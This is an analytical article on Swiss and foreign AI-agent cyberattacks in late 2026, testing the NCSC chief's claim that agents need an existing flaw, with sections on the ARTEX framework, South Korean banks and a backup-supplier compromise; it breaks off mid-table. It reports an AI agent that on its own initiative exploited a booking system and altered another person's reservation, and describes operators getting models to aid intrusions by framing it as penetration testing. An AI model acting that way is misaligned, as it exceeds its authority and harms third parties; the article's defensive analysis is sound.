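# The Swiss cyber chief's argument that AI agents cannot breach a system without an existing flaw

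## What Schütz said and what the argument claims

In late November 2026, Florian Schütz, the director of Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told the public broadcaster SRF, "If there is no vulnerability, even an AI agent cannot get into a system." He was discussing the country's first confirmed cyberattacks with AI agents. The English wording comes from YAC News' *Switzerland confirms first AI-agent attacks, with four of five breaching systems* (2026), which dates the interview to the evening of 25 November. Constantin's *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) dates it to the 26th. SRF broadcasts in German, so the exact English phrasing should not be given much weight. The word "vulnerability" does matter, however, because the NCSC's usual German term for it, *Schwachstelle*, literally means "weak spot" and can refer to a bad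 password as easily as a programming error.

An argument about defence rests on Schütz's remark. If every break-in needs an existing flaw, the right response to AI agents seems to be the security work that organisations should have been doing anyway, only faster. That conclusion also depends on other assumptions.

The NCSC is the Swiss federal government's competence centre for cybersecurity and sits in the Federal Department of Defence, Civil Protection and Sport. Companies, public bodies, schools and private citizens turn to it first when they have a cyber problem, and it coordinates the national cyberstrategy. Its German name is Bundesamt für Cybersicherheit, or BACS. (Britain's agency with the same initials, the UK NCSC, is a separate body.)

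Much of what the office knows comes from reports. Since April 2025, operators of critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and telecoms suppliers, have had to report cyberattacks within 24 hours, and anyone else may report voluntarily. YAC News puts the totals for the first half of 2026 at 200 mandatory and 27,128 voluntary reports. Most reports have little to do with break-ins. Of the 35,727 reports in the NCSC's *Semi-Annual Report 2025/I* (2025), 58% concerned fraud. Schütz therefore learns of many incidents, but mainly those that victims notice and report, which would not include an undetected break-in by an AI agent.

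### The basic terms

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction. A language model by itself only produces text, but if a program runs its commands and returns the results, the model can use them to choose what to try next.

An agentic offensive framework is software that puts such agents to work on breaking into systems. The term comes from the NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the notice of 24 November 2026 in which the office confirmed the attacks. The agents search for weaknesses, pick attack tools, judge the results and continue from there. When a defence stops them, they switch to another known method. A human intruder follows much the same steps, but more slowly. Security specialists use the same frameworks for penetration tests, in which a client permits them to try to break into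 its network, so having a framework does not show what someone intends to do with it.

The term "flaw", or weakness, is deliberately broad. It covers anything that lets an unauthorised person in, including software errors, wrong settings, weak or stolen passwords and misplaced trust in a supplier.

An internet-facing system is one that anyone on the internet can reach and try to attack. Examples include a company's website, its webmail login and the VPN gateway staff use to connect from home. A payroll server that only machines inside the building can reach is not internet-facing. An agent with no existing access to an organisation's systems has to start with an internet-facing system, a person or a supplier.

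A programmer's mistake may sit in a product for years without anyone noticing. If a well-meaning researcher finds it before an attacker does, the researcher tells the maker, who writes a patch, a software update that removes the flaw. The maker then announces the flaw and the patch, usually with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. From that day it is called a published flaw.

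If an attacker instead finds the mistake first and starts using it before the maker has a fix, it is called an unknown flaw, or zero-day. The name "zero-day" means that the maker has had zero days to repair it. "Unknown" is slightly misleading because the attacker knows about the flaw, although the maker usually doesn't.

A published flaw remains open on each customer's system until that customer installs the patch. Attackers read the announcements too, so the flaw is most dangerous between the announcement and the installation.

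### Six kinds of flaw

For judging Schütz's argument, the useful way to sort flaws is by who could have known about them and who could have closed them.

- Weak or default passwords. A device leaves the factory with a password that anyone can look up, and nobody changes it, or an employee picks something guessable. The owner can find most of these in an afternoon and fix them for nothing.
- Wrong settings. The software does what its maker intended, but the owner has set it up badly, for instance by leaving a database open to the whole internet. No patch will help, because nothing in the product is broken.
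- Published flaws with a patch. The error is public and the repair exists. What remains is whether the owner installed it in time.
- Undiscovered errors of a familiar type in an organisation's own software. The type may be decades old and in every textbook, such as a page that fails to check whose record it is showing. Nobody has noticed this particular instance. It has no CVE number, and no outside maker will ever send a patch, so the organisation or its contractor has to find and repair it.
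- Unknown flaws in widely used products. The customer cannot repair the product and usually has no way of knowing that it needs repair. Until the maker ships a patch, the customer can only limit who reaches the product and what an intruder could do from there.
- Stolen credentials, or trust in a supplier or person. The attacker logs in with a real password, arrives through a supplier's connection, or talks an employee into opening the door. Every piece of software involved may be working perfectly.

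The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Netzwoche's *KI-Agent hackt Buchungssystem auf eigene Faust* (2026) describes an AI agent in Australia that, on its own initiative, exploited a weakness in a booking system and tampered with another person's reservation. If the business wrote the system itself, the weakness looks like an undiscovered error of a familiar type. If it bought the system from a company with thousands of customers, the same error belongs with the unknown flaws in widely used products, and the business could have done much less about it. A flaw can also change category. Once the maker publishes a patch for a previously unknown error, it becomes a published flaw and the burden shifts to the customer.

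Attackers can also chain flaws together. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, warned in *Faster AI attacks call for greater resilience* (2026) that advanced AI models can help attackers find and combine vulnerabilities faster. This is a problem for defenders who fix flaws in order of severity, because two flaws that each look harmless can go unfixed for a year and may together allow a breach.

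### From the sentence to the advice

Read literally, Schütz's sentence means that every break-in uses some weakness that already existed. We can call this the definitional reading, because it is true almost by definition. Investigators count whatever let the intruder in as the flaw, whether it was a programming error, a reused password or an obliging help-desk employee, so it is hard to describe a break-in that would count against the claim. Schütz spoke only of getting in, so the claim does not cover attacks that never enter a system, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stops responding.

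If "vulnerability" means only a software error, Schütz's statement has real content but is false. The NCSC itself lists default and easily guessed passwords, alongside known software vulnerabilities, among the things agents exploit, and an agent can guess a password without any software error. The broad sense is therefore the more charitable reading, but the statement can hardly be wrong in that sense.

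Schütz's claim is nearly a truism, but it is a fair reply to anyone who imagines that an AI agent can get through sound defences by cleverness alone, and a frightened managing director may need to hear it. It is equally true of human attackers, and of all six kinds of flaw, so it doesn't help a security team decide where to spend its limited time. It also guarantees safety only for a system with no vulnerabilities, and hardly any organisation can verify that its system has none.

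The practical advice is to do the basics faster: change the passwords, take systems off the internet where possible, require a second proof of identity at login, and install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours, as the NCSC now asks. This may well be good advice, but it does not follow from the definitional reading unless two further claims hold.

One reading of the argument is empirical and holds that AI agents now get in mostly through weaknesses that defenders already know about or could easily find. Since this is a claim about frequency, cases can count for or against it. If agents mostly got in through errors that nobody had noticed, a company could do all the basics perfectly and still lose its data.

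The argument depends heavily on the word "easily". A small firm will not find an error in its own booking page by looking at it, but a careful penetration tester might, and so might an AI agent that the firm runs on its own software before somebody else does. As such tools get cheaper, more flaws become easy to find, but only for defenders who use them. The NCSC's list of basics includes regular penetration tests, so it already goes a little beyond well-known flaws.

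The other claim, the feasibility premise, is that defenders can close those weaknesses before an agent reaches them. This looks easy for a default password, which the owner has usually had years to change. It is harder for a newly published flaw, because attackers and defenders can both start work as soon as it is announced. The defender has to hear of the flaw, work out which machines have it, make sure the update will not break anything and install it, while the attacker only has to find one machine that has not been updated.

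The NCSC observed that agents often need only a fraction of the time a human would take to find and exploit vulnerable systems. That speed makes quick patching more urgent, but it is also a reason to doubt that quick patching will be enough. The AFM, like the Swiss, recommended stronger basic security, patch management, monitoring and incident response. It also noted that small and medium-sized enterprises with less advanced security or older systems may be relatively more exposed. These organisations are the least able to patch overnight, so the assumption that flaws can be fixed in time is probably weakest for them.

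Neither claim has to hold without exception. The argument depends on how often each one fails, and for whom. If seven agents in ten got in through known weaknesses, closing those would still be the best use of most defenders' time. A patch installed on the third day is too late to stop an agent that came on the second, but it still stops later ones.

An invented example shows how the definitional and empirical readings differ. A local contractor wrote a dental practice's online appointment page in 2019 and forgot one check, so one patient can open another patient's records. In 2026 an agent probes the page, finds the gap and copies everything. The definitional reading holds, because the flaw had existed for seven years. The empirical reading does not fit this break-in, because nobody knew of the flaw, no catalogue listed it, and the practice had installed every update it was offered.

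Now suppose the contractor did the job properly. The practice also uses a vendor's remote-access product, and at six on a Friday evening the vendor announces a serious flaw in it and releases a patch. The practice's only IT support person comes on Mondays, and the agent gets in at three on Saturday morning. As in the first case, the dentist loses the records even though Schütz's sentence is true. This time the flaw was public and the fix was free, consistent with the empirical reading, but the feasibility premise fails because nobody was there to install the patch in time.

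Real attacks cannot refute the definitional reading of the argument, so they cannot lend it much support either. On that reading, every breach uses an existing flaw, so a finding that the agent used one adds no information. Investigators can learn more by asking which weakness it was, who knew of it beforehand, and whether the victim had time to close it.

### The words, the gloss and the headlines

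Schütz spoke of whether a vulnerability exists and did not say that anyone has to know about it. "Existing" and "known" are easy to confuse because the flaws people discuss are already known, but most software errors exist for a long time before anybody finds them. If an AI system finds a mistake in an old program that every human reviewer had missed, and an attacker then uses it, that is consistent with Schütz's statement because the flaw already existed.

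It does not fit the interpretation often given to the sentence, that AI only speeds up the use of weaknesses everyone already knows. Swiss officials have come close to saying this. According to the NCSC's *Report on the influence of artificial intelligence in cybersecurity* (2025), the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, concluded in December 2025 that AI acts as a catalyst for existing trends in cybersecurity and does not change the fundamentals. Eleven months later, the NCSC wrote in its notice that AI-enabled attacks greatly increase the speed of common attack methods. The German text, BACS's *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten*, uses the phrase *gängige Angriffsmethoden*, meaning methods in general use.

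Neither statement contains the word "only". A common method also differs from a known flaw, because an agent can use a textbook technique to exploit an undiscovered error in a page nobody has tested. The NCSC's sentence covers that case, but the gloss does not.

The office also claimed less about known flaws in its notice than some retellings suggest. In both languages it wrote that such agents exploit, "for example" (*beispielsweise*), default or easily guessed passwords and known vulnerabilities. This describes the tools in general and leaves room for other ways in. YAC News reported it as a finding about the Swiss cases, writing that the agents "exploited default or easily guessed passwords and known vulnerabilities". Later in the same article, it notes that the office has not disclosed which vulnerabilities the attackers used. The second statement is safer to rely on. The notice offers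 some support for the empirical reading, as an informed official's impression of how these tools usually work, but it does not include a count of cases.

The headlines differed in emphasis. For search results and social media, The Next Web gave Constantin's article the title "Swiss cyber chief: AI agents 'cannot get into a system' without a flaw". This is a fair summary, but "flaw" sounds more like a software bug than *Schwachstelle* does, and a hurried reader could conclude that a fully updated system is safe, which Schütz did not say. Swiss editors working from the notice chose more alarming headlines. Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026) had "100% Erfolgsquote", a success rate of 100%, in its headline, but Schütz gave numbers in the SRF interview a day or two later that lowered this figure. Kleinschmidt (2026), in *«Wendepunkt»: Erstmals greifen KI-Agenten kritische Infrastrukturen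 in der Schweiz an*, led with the word for a turning point, in quotation marks. The German notice does not use that word and describes a *Wandel*, a change.

Schütz himself seems to take a position between the two moods. Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reports that in early December he did not expect a great "apocalypse" of attacks, though they were becoming faster and more intense. That week his office advised updating software regularly, using two-factor authentication where possible and connecting systems to the internet only when necessary.

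## The Swiss attacks of November and December 2026

The NCSC published its notice on Tuesday, 24 November 2026, without giving the number of cases. It wrote that the first reports had arrived "in recent days" and that the victims included companies and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors. It also said that in every attack it knew of, the intruders had got into the victim's IT systems. The headline about a 100% success rate was based on that statement.

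Schütz gave numbers within two days. According to Constantin, he told SRF of five confirmed attacks, four of which were break-ins. Three of the five hit operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded. The other two attacks must therefore have succeeded as well, and their victims were probably the small and medium-sized companies that had come forward voluntarily. Constantin points out that four break-ins is one fewer than the notice implied, and that SRF did not explain the change. Both statements may have been true when made, if the office knew of four attacks on Tuesday, all successful, and heard of a failed fifth before the interview.

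Corriere del Ticino misreported the figures almost at once. *Per la prima volta ciberattacchi alle infrastrutture critiche* (2026) cited the same interview but reported five cases, two of which had succeeded. The newspaper seems to have taken the figure for critical infrastructure as the total.

Schütz also said that there had been no major outages. The NCSC told Corriere del Ticino that attackers are usually after money, and that they may want to steal data, encrypt systems and demand a ransom, or sell their access to other criminals. The lack of major outages is therefore only partly reassuring, because an intruder who plans to sell access has good reason to leave the victim's systems running normally.

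By 2 December, ten institutions in four sectors had been attacked, three of them successfully. Netzwoche, citing SRF, reported that six attacks targeted cantonal authorities and one of those succeeded. Attackers also got into an IT service provider and an educational institution, and failed at two financial companies. Schütz's remark that he expected no great "apocalypse" appeared alongside these figures. The remark was calmer than the notice, which had forecast more fast and successful attacks, but he did not withdraw that forecast. The office added that it had seen no targeted attacks of this kind on individuals' online banking.

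The December total of three successful attacks is lower than the four Schütz had counted a week earlier, most likely because the December figures cover only critical infrastructure and leave out the smaller companies. If so, known attacks on critical infrastructure rose from three to ten in about a week, and successful ones from two to three. The NCSC uses the term "critical infrastructure" broadly, to include cantonal administrations and an educational institution.

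On 7 December, *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (Inside IT, 2026) carried a news-agency report of twelve notifications of attacks on critical infrastructure. An NCSC spokeswoman described the same ten cases as before and one more, a successful attack in the postal sector under a bug-bounty programme, in which an organisation pays outside researchers to find weaknesses. The researchers were paid. The report did not describe the twelfth case.

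| Date of the figure | Total | Successful | What the count seems to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November | No number given | All | Every attack the NCSC knew of, on companies and critical infrastructure alike |
| 25 or 26 November | 5 cases | 4 | Three attacks on critical infrastructure, two of them successful, and two others, probably on smaller companies |
| 2 December | 10 institutions | 3 | Probably critical infrastructure only |
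| 7 December | 12 reports | 4 of the 11 described | Critical infrastructure only, including one paid security test |

### Why these counts give no success rate

The agents' success rate fell from 100% to 80% to 30% in eight days. It seems unlikely that the agents got so much worse in a week, or that Swiss defences got so much better.

The change was probably in the reporting. Before 24 November, a cantonal IT department that blocked an odd-looking intrusion attempt had little reason to tell anyone that an AI agent might be behind it. Afterwards it had a reason, and it also had help in recognising such agents, because the NCSC shares technical signs of these tools with operators of critical infrastructure. The statistics in the NCSC's *Current figures* include incidents that someone caught early and that did no damage, so failed attacks can enter the count, but only if somebody notices and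 reports them.

The published figures can greatly overstate how often the agents succeed and, at the same time, greatly understate the damage. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent tries 1,000 Swiss systems and gets into three. The three victims report it, and so do seven of the 997 organisations that kept it out. The NCSC then has ten reports, three of them about successful attacks, which gives a success rate of 30% when the true rate is 0.3%. If the agent also got into another 30 systems without anyone noticing, the true rate would be 3.3%, still far below 30%, but there would be eleven times as many victims as the NCSC had counted.

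The unit being counted also changes, from attacks to cases, then institutions and finally reports. Six cantonal authorities could have faced six unrelated attackers, or one person who used one tool against all of them on the same afternoon. The postal case also differs from the others because the organisation had invited the attack.

### Whose attacks come to light

Operators of critical infrastructure have had to report cyberattacks to the NCSC since April 2025, which partly determines which attacks it hears about. The NCSC's *Cyberthreat level remains high* (2026) announced the first half-yearly report to include these mandatory notifications. *AI-powered cyberattacks*, by the company Penta, gives totals of 145 mandatory reports and about 29,000 voluntary ones for the second half of 2025. The mandatory reports averaged between five and six a week. YAC News gives a figure of 200 for the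 first half of 2026, which would be nearly eight a week.

Twelve reports of AI agents in roughly three weeks is a lot by comparison. If the total number of reports has stayed within that range, these twelve would make up between half and 70% of it. AI agents may now be carrying out that share of the attacks, or operators may have started labeling as AI some attacks they would have reported anyway. Both explanations are plausible, and the totals alone are not enough to distinguish them.

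A small manufacturer or a dental practice generally has no such duty. If the December figures exclude voluntary reports, they omit the organisations with the least money for security, for which the feasibility premise is weakest.

### What the NCSC disclosed and what it withheld

The notice contains almost nothing about the individual cases beyond a general description of agents that quickly exploit weak passwords and published flaws, and switch methods when a defence stops them.

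The switching deserves more attention. A company that has updated its VPN gateway but left a guessable password on its webmail might once have escaped a breach because a human intruder got bored at the gateway and moved on to another target. An agent can try the webmail next with almost no extra effort or expense for whoever runs it. An outdated gateway and a guessable password are both ordinary flaws of the kind the empirical reading covers. But the company now has to fix all such flaws, because fixing most of them protects it less than it used to.

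Two of the office's claims about the trend are hard to interpret. It expects attacks with a "correspondingly higher success rate", but gives neither the rate nor a baseline. It also wrote that the number of AI agents accessible over the internet, such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, had almost doubled since October. That number could include different programs or running copies of a few programs, but either way it does not measure attacks. Inside IT's report of 7 December nevertheless put this passage under a subheading about attacks doubling.

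The office has not named the victims or disclosed which tools the attackers used in the Swiss cases, which flaws let them in, or how it established that AI agents were involved. According to Inside IT, it treats reports as confidential and publishes information about an incident only if this helps to protect others or the victim agrees. That rule is sensible for an office that depends so heavily on voluntary reports, but it would not prevent the NCSC from publishing an anonymous tally of how many agents got in by password, by published flaw or by something else. Neither the notice nor the later figures include such a tally.

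It has not explained how it recognised the agents, which is a bigger problem than it may seem. The signs it shares with operators presumably let them spot traces of particular tools. Such traces can show which software ran, but much less about how far a person was steering it. The notice's phrase "carried out with the assistance of an AI agent" could describe an intrusion that an agent ran from start to finish, or one in which a skilled criminal gave it the tedious parts.

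### The breach at the University of Lugano

One victim, the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) in Lugano, has given a public account. On 19 November, five days before the NCSC's notice, it announced that outsiders had accessed data on one of its servers between 9 and 17 November. Corriere del Ticino quoted the statement at length in *L'USI vittima di un «incidente informatico»* (2026). The attackers had exploited a vulnerability in the software of an online forms system, which the university used for certain job applications, scholarship requests and surveys. The server held people's answers and attached documents. The university secured the server, told the authorities and the people whose data might be affected, and brought in outside specialists.

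The university did not mention AI in the passages reported by Corriere del Ticino and laRegione in *Attacco hacker all'Università della Svizzera italiana* (2026), and it was still checking the causes and extent of the breach. A day later, in an interview for Corriere del Ticino's *L'attacco hacker all'USI?* (2026), its operating director, Alan Valnegri, called it a new-generation attack by AI agents, which constantly search the network for vulnerabilities. He said the agents had found and used a flaw in one of the university's programs, and that they had left traces in the forms system and disrupted it, which alerted the staff.

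So the university noticed because the attacker was clumsy. The newspaper dates the thefts to 9 and 17 November, while the university's statement gives the whole period between them. Either way, it looks as if nobody noticed the first access for about a week. A more careful intruder might have taken the same files without the theft ever being detected or counted. USI is very probably the educational institution in the NCSC's December figures, although the office has not confirmed it.

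Valnegri said that the university had warned 8,000 users. Netzwoche, following SRF, reports that the attackers took the data of about 8,000, but the actual number could be lower because the university wrote to people whose data might have been compromised. Valnegri's main worry was identity theft, with someone using the stolen documents to apply to authorities, banks or insurers in the victims' names.

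There is little public evidence that an AI agent was involved. According to Netzwoche, Valnegri inferred an automated attack from the system logs, because the attacker had accessed all the files at the same time. That is good evidence of automation but poor evidence of a language model, because an ordinary script can also copy everything at once, and criminals used such scripts long before AI agents existed. A record of how the attacker found the flaw, and of what it tried next when something failed, would be better evidence. The forensic analysis was still under way when Valnegri first blamed AI agents. He expected the trail to end at servers in places that he said guarantee anonymity, including the Netherlands, so the operator and the tool may never be identified.

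For Schütz's argument, it matters more whether the flaw was already public, and whether a patch existed on 9 November. Neither fact has emerged. In the published accounts, the university names no product and mentions no CVE number or update. Valnegri spoke of a flaw in "one of our" programs, which could mean software the university wrote or merely used. He said that the university constantly updated its monitoring systems and that they had protected it until then. But a university can keep its monitoring up to date and still run an old version of a forms program.

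The answer would determine whether the case supports the empirical reading. If the maker released a patch in September, the university had two months to install it, and USI is a clear example for that reading. If the patch came out on 8 November, the flaw was public but the university had only one day to act. If the maker learned of the flaw only after the attack, or if the university wrote the software itself and never spotted the error, installing every available update would not have helped. The university could hardly have taken the forms offline either, because applicants needed access to them.

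### How far the cases support the empirical reading

The type of flaw is publicly known for only one of the twelve reports, and only to the extent that it was a software flaw and not a bad password. No Swiss case has been confirmed as an agent entering through either a published flaw with an available patch or an unknown flaw.

The postal case, however, weakly suggests that a list of known flaws would not have been enough. Bug-bounty programmes normally pay only for weaknesses that the organisation did not already know about. If this one followed the usual practice, the researchers found something the owner had missed. The owner might still have found it easily by running the same kind of tool first, and the empirical reading allows for that.

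The failed attacks are more encouraging for Schütz. Five of the six attacks on cantonal authorities failed, as did both attacks on financial companies. After a week of headlines about a perfect record, these failures show that AI agents do not get into every system they try. The NCSC has not explained why the attacks failed. Installing software updates promptly and requiring a second proof of identity at login may have stopped them, as Schütz's argument would predict. But an alert administrator may also have cut the connection, or the person running the agent may have moved on to easier targets.

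In Corriere del Ticino's *Gli agenti IA?* (2026), Stefano Zanero, professor of computer security at the Politecnico di Milano, likened AI agents to an attack by many drunk and not very good hackers. This fits the measured view, since such attackers would mostly get in through existing flaws, and might well break something in the process, as happened in Lugano. The comparison describes a threat that relies on numbers, but it is one expert's impression and doesn't show how often the flaws were already known.

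The best Swiss support for the empirical reading is still the NCSC's general description. NCSC staff have seen reports that the public has not, and they would have had little reason to single out passwords and known vulnerabilities if all the cases had involved something else. But they wrote it after a handful of cases, quite possibly four, which they had known about for only a few days.

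## The ARTEX attacks and the official warnings

The NCSC gave ARTEX as one of two examples when it wrote that the number of AI agents accessible over the internet had almost doubled. The NCSC has not said whether anyone used ARTEX against a Swiss victim. Other countries know much more about ARTEX, and on 13 November 2026 the FBI published a list of the ways attackers got into their victims' systems. The Swiss have not published such a list.

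### How ARTEX works and how it spread

ARTEX is an open-source penetration-testing tool, so anyone can download, copy and change it. The operator gives it a goal in ordinary language. ARTEX turns the goal into machine commands, which several specialised agents carry out, from the first survey of a target to the theft of its data. The FBI wrote in *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) that this takes minimal human interaction once the operator has set the objective. It used the term "super intelligence (SI) agents", but US agencies now use "super intelligence" as their label for AI, as Constantin explains in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026).

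ARTEX contains no language model, so the operator has to connect an outside one, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' copies that analysts examined, with DeepSeek's Flash family well ahead. The FBI attributed this to the models' capability, low cost and lack of observable guardrails when the operator presents the work as penetration testing. Model providers would find it hard to stop ARTEX, because an attacker who loses access to one model can connect another.

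According to the FBI, a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August. Attackers were using the tool by August at the latest, so legitimate testers had it to themselves for a few weeks at most. On 8 October, when investigators were already finding traces of ARTEX at South Korean banks, the developer published a statement saying that malicious actors had abused it. The developer said the tool was meant for authorised tests within a defined scope, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, and withdrew the code.

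By then it was too late for withdrawing the code to have much effect. Other people had already made copies and modified versions, and a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO, was also in circulation. In early November the security firm Censys counted more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the control panels from which operators direct the agents, that anyone on the internet could reach. That count excludes consoles behind firewalls. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a much larger count from The Hacker News of 8,427 exposed consoles in data from 1 June to 24 November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the developer took the code down.

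Censys seems to have counted the consoles online at one time, while the larger figure covers every console that appeared over almost six months. In the larger count, 90% of the consoles appeared after the withdrawal, which shows how little it achieved. But some of them belong to researchers and authorised testers, many of whom must have looked for a copy after hearing about the bank attacks. A console can also be used for a single experiment or for attacks on hundreds of companies. Like the Swiss figure, these counts show how available the tool is, not how many break-ins it has caused.

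### Three hours from target to control

The FBI listed victims or targets in finance, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged, administrator-level access in under three hours.

That figure seems to come from Microsoft, which reported it in October for a single group of attackers. Canadian officials later gave the same interval for incidents they had handled. The figure describes the fastest cases, and nobody has published an average.

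Three hours is alarming for anyone who has to respond to an intrusion, but the figure is easy to misuse when judging the feasibility premise. The three hours start when the attacker picks a target, not when the flaw appears or is announced. The defender may have had years to change an old password, or no realistic chance to patch a flaw published that morning. The FBI did not say how many intrusions of either kind it knew of.

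The alert appeared during a series of computer outages in the United States. Microsoft 365 failed on the Thursday, flights were halted nationwide on the Friday, and several large banks had problems on the Monday. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, reported that officials had not linked any of the outages to ARTEX or to cyberattacks in general.

### The South Korean financial firms

The attacks on South Korean financial firms began on Thursday, 1 October. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) reports that by the following Monday the attacks had hit seven firms and exposed information on more than 67,000 people. The FBI used about the same figure in its alert six weeks later and described the attacks as financially motivated.

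By then the figure was probably too low. On 14 October, the country's Financial Services Commission put the total at 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). But the commission was counting suspected attacks by any AI agent, and the FBI may have wanted only those with evidence of ARTEX.

Lee (2026) reports in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* that Shinhan Bank had about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89. If these numbers belong to the same attacks as the total of 67,000, the other four firms account for some 42,000 people, well over half. At Shinhan the attackers got names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits, and a caller who knows someone's loan limit can quite easily pose as the bank.

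The security company CrowdStrike thought the attacker was possibly a Chinese speaker motivated by money. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike found the attacker had run ARTEX with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and xAI's Grok line, in separate sessions of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. A week after the first attacks, police were still trying to establish whether the attacker was an individual or an organised group. Before such tools existed, simultaneous intrusions at several banks would have been fairly strong evidence of a group.

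Public accounts of the investigation do not identify the flaws used in the attacks. One indirect clue is that regulators had found security deficiencies at 130 (23%) of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed by 8 October. If officials could find these deficiencies within about a week of the first attack, the firms presumably could have found them too, as the empirical reading would predict. But the attacks may not have exploited any of these deficiencies, and the word "deficiency" may cover anything from an open database to a missing document. It would help to know how many of the 16 victims were among the 130.

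### Entry through a backup supplier

ConnectWise, an American company, sells software to managed service providers, which look after IT for smaller businesses. Its Cloud Backup product, formerly SkyKick, backs up customers' Microsoft 365 data, so it needs permission to enter each customer's "tenant", the part of Microsoft's service reserved for that customer. In October 2026 attackers used the product's credentials to enter customers' tenants.

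*MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026) describes the response at one service provider, Progressive Computing in Yonkers, New York. Its co-founder Robert Cioffi learned on 16 October that somebody was using a compromised ConnectWise credential to get into Microsoft 365. His staff had used the product involved on only a couple of projects, yet they needed several hours to establish that neither the company nor its customers were affected. One customer had a different SkyKick product, which was already disabled.

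ConnectWise published an advisory on 17 October about unauthorised application identities, which are accounts for programs instead of people, and suspended the service. It came back on 28 October, according to Kovar (2026) in *ConnectWise CTO*. The suspension affected thousands of service providers. They then had to grant access again for each tenant, which took five to ten minutes each time, according to Burke (2026) in *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running*. In the meantime the company said it had seen "no successful threat activity" in its own environments, but the attackers were after its customers' environments, and McCallion (2026) noted in *ConnectWise breach* that its partners might still be at risk.

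Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed the attack to Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX to speed up the compromise. In *AI, Scripts, Operator*, the security firm Huntress, which had warned Cioffi, found activity consistent with a human operator directing scripted tools.

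It is unclear how many customers the attackers entered. The FBI's alert exists in two versions. In one, the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants, but in the text that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced on 19 November, it "resulted in attempted sign-ins to" them. Microsoft's original wording was ambiguous. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft's researchers as saying that the group used automation to "reach more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute".

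The word "attempted" is very likely right. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* also interpreted Microsoft's statement as referring to attempts, and the FBI probably corrected its wording. Microsoft added that most of the group's targeting had failed, although the attackers gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations", as Greig reported in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026). So 2,250 is a rough upper limit on the number of tenants entered in that burst, and the true number could be far smaller. At 2,900 attempts a minute, the agents could have tried each of the 2,250 once in 47 seconds.

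For a customer whose tenant the attackers did enter, the weakness was trust in a supplier. The customer knew it had granted the access but could not have known that somebody else now held the credential, and there was no update to install. It could have refused the permission, but then it would have had no backup from this product, and keeping backups is standard security advice. Schütz's sentence covers the case only if a reasonable decision to trust a backup company counts as a vulnerability. The case is a clear counterexample to the empirical reading, at least from the customer's side. Whether ConnectWise could have prevented the theft of its credential is a separate question, and the public accounts do not explain how the attackers obtained it.

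Some people in the industry draw a lesson closer to Schütz's. In *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026), Dustin Bolander, who runs a Microsoft 365 management company, says that service providers could once make some mistakes and get by on luck, but that AI agents have removed "any margin of error" for those weak on the fundamentals.

### The Italian warning and the FBI's December notice

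Italy's national cybersecurity agency, the ACN, gave its own warning in the same week as the Swiss. Its incident-response team said agentic AI could compromise numerous systems within a few hours, according to Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026). The agency urged the heads of companies and public bodies to clear their "technological debt", the old systems and postponed repairs that most large organisations have, and separately issued six rules for securing infrastructure, as Sky TG24 reported in *Cybersecurity, come proteggere le aziende dagli attacchi hacker AI* (2026).

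A day later, Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026) reported traces of AI agents in attacks on Italian targets. The ACN's director, Andrea Quacivi, warned that this technical debt could become fatal. His diagnosis restates the empirical reading, because an organisation usually knows which of its systems are old. It also shows a problem with the feasibility premise. If a hospital has failed for eight years to replace a system, an appeal to do so without delay will not quickly produce the money or staff.

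On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI attack tools in general. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. The FBI named no victims and did not say how many incidents there had been. Most usefully, it noted that such attacks generally chain several low-level misconfigurations to gain administrative control.

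This doesn't quite fit the empirical reading. The owner may have known about all of those misconfigurations, perhaps from last year's audit, and rated each as minor. But the owner would still have missed the danger, because it came from combining them in a way nobody had tried.

### The FBI's list of ways in

The November alert includes a table of what attackers using ARTEX did at each stage of an intrusion. Fifteen entries cover how they first got in. The FBI classified these by technique, so sorting them into the six kinds of flaw takes some judgement.

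| Kind of flaw | What the FBI listed | Who could have closed it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or default passwords | Weak administrator passwords, and administrator passwords left readable in a website's code | The owner, usually at once |
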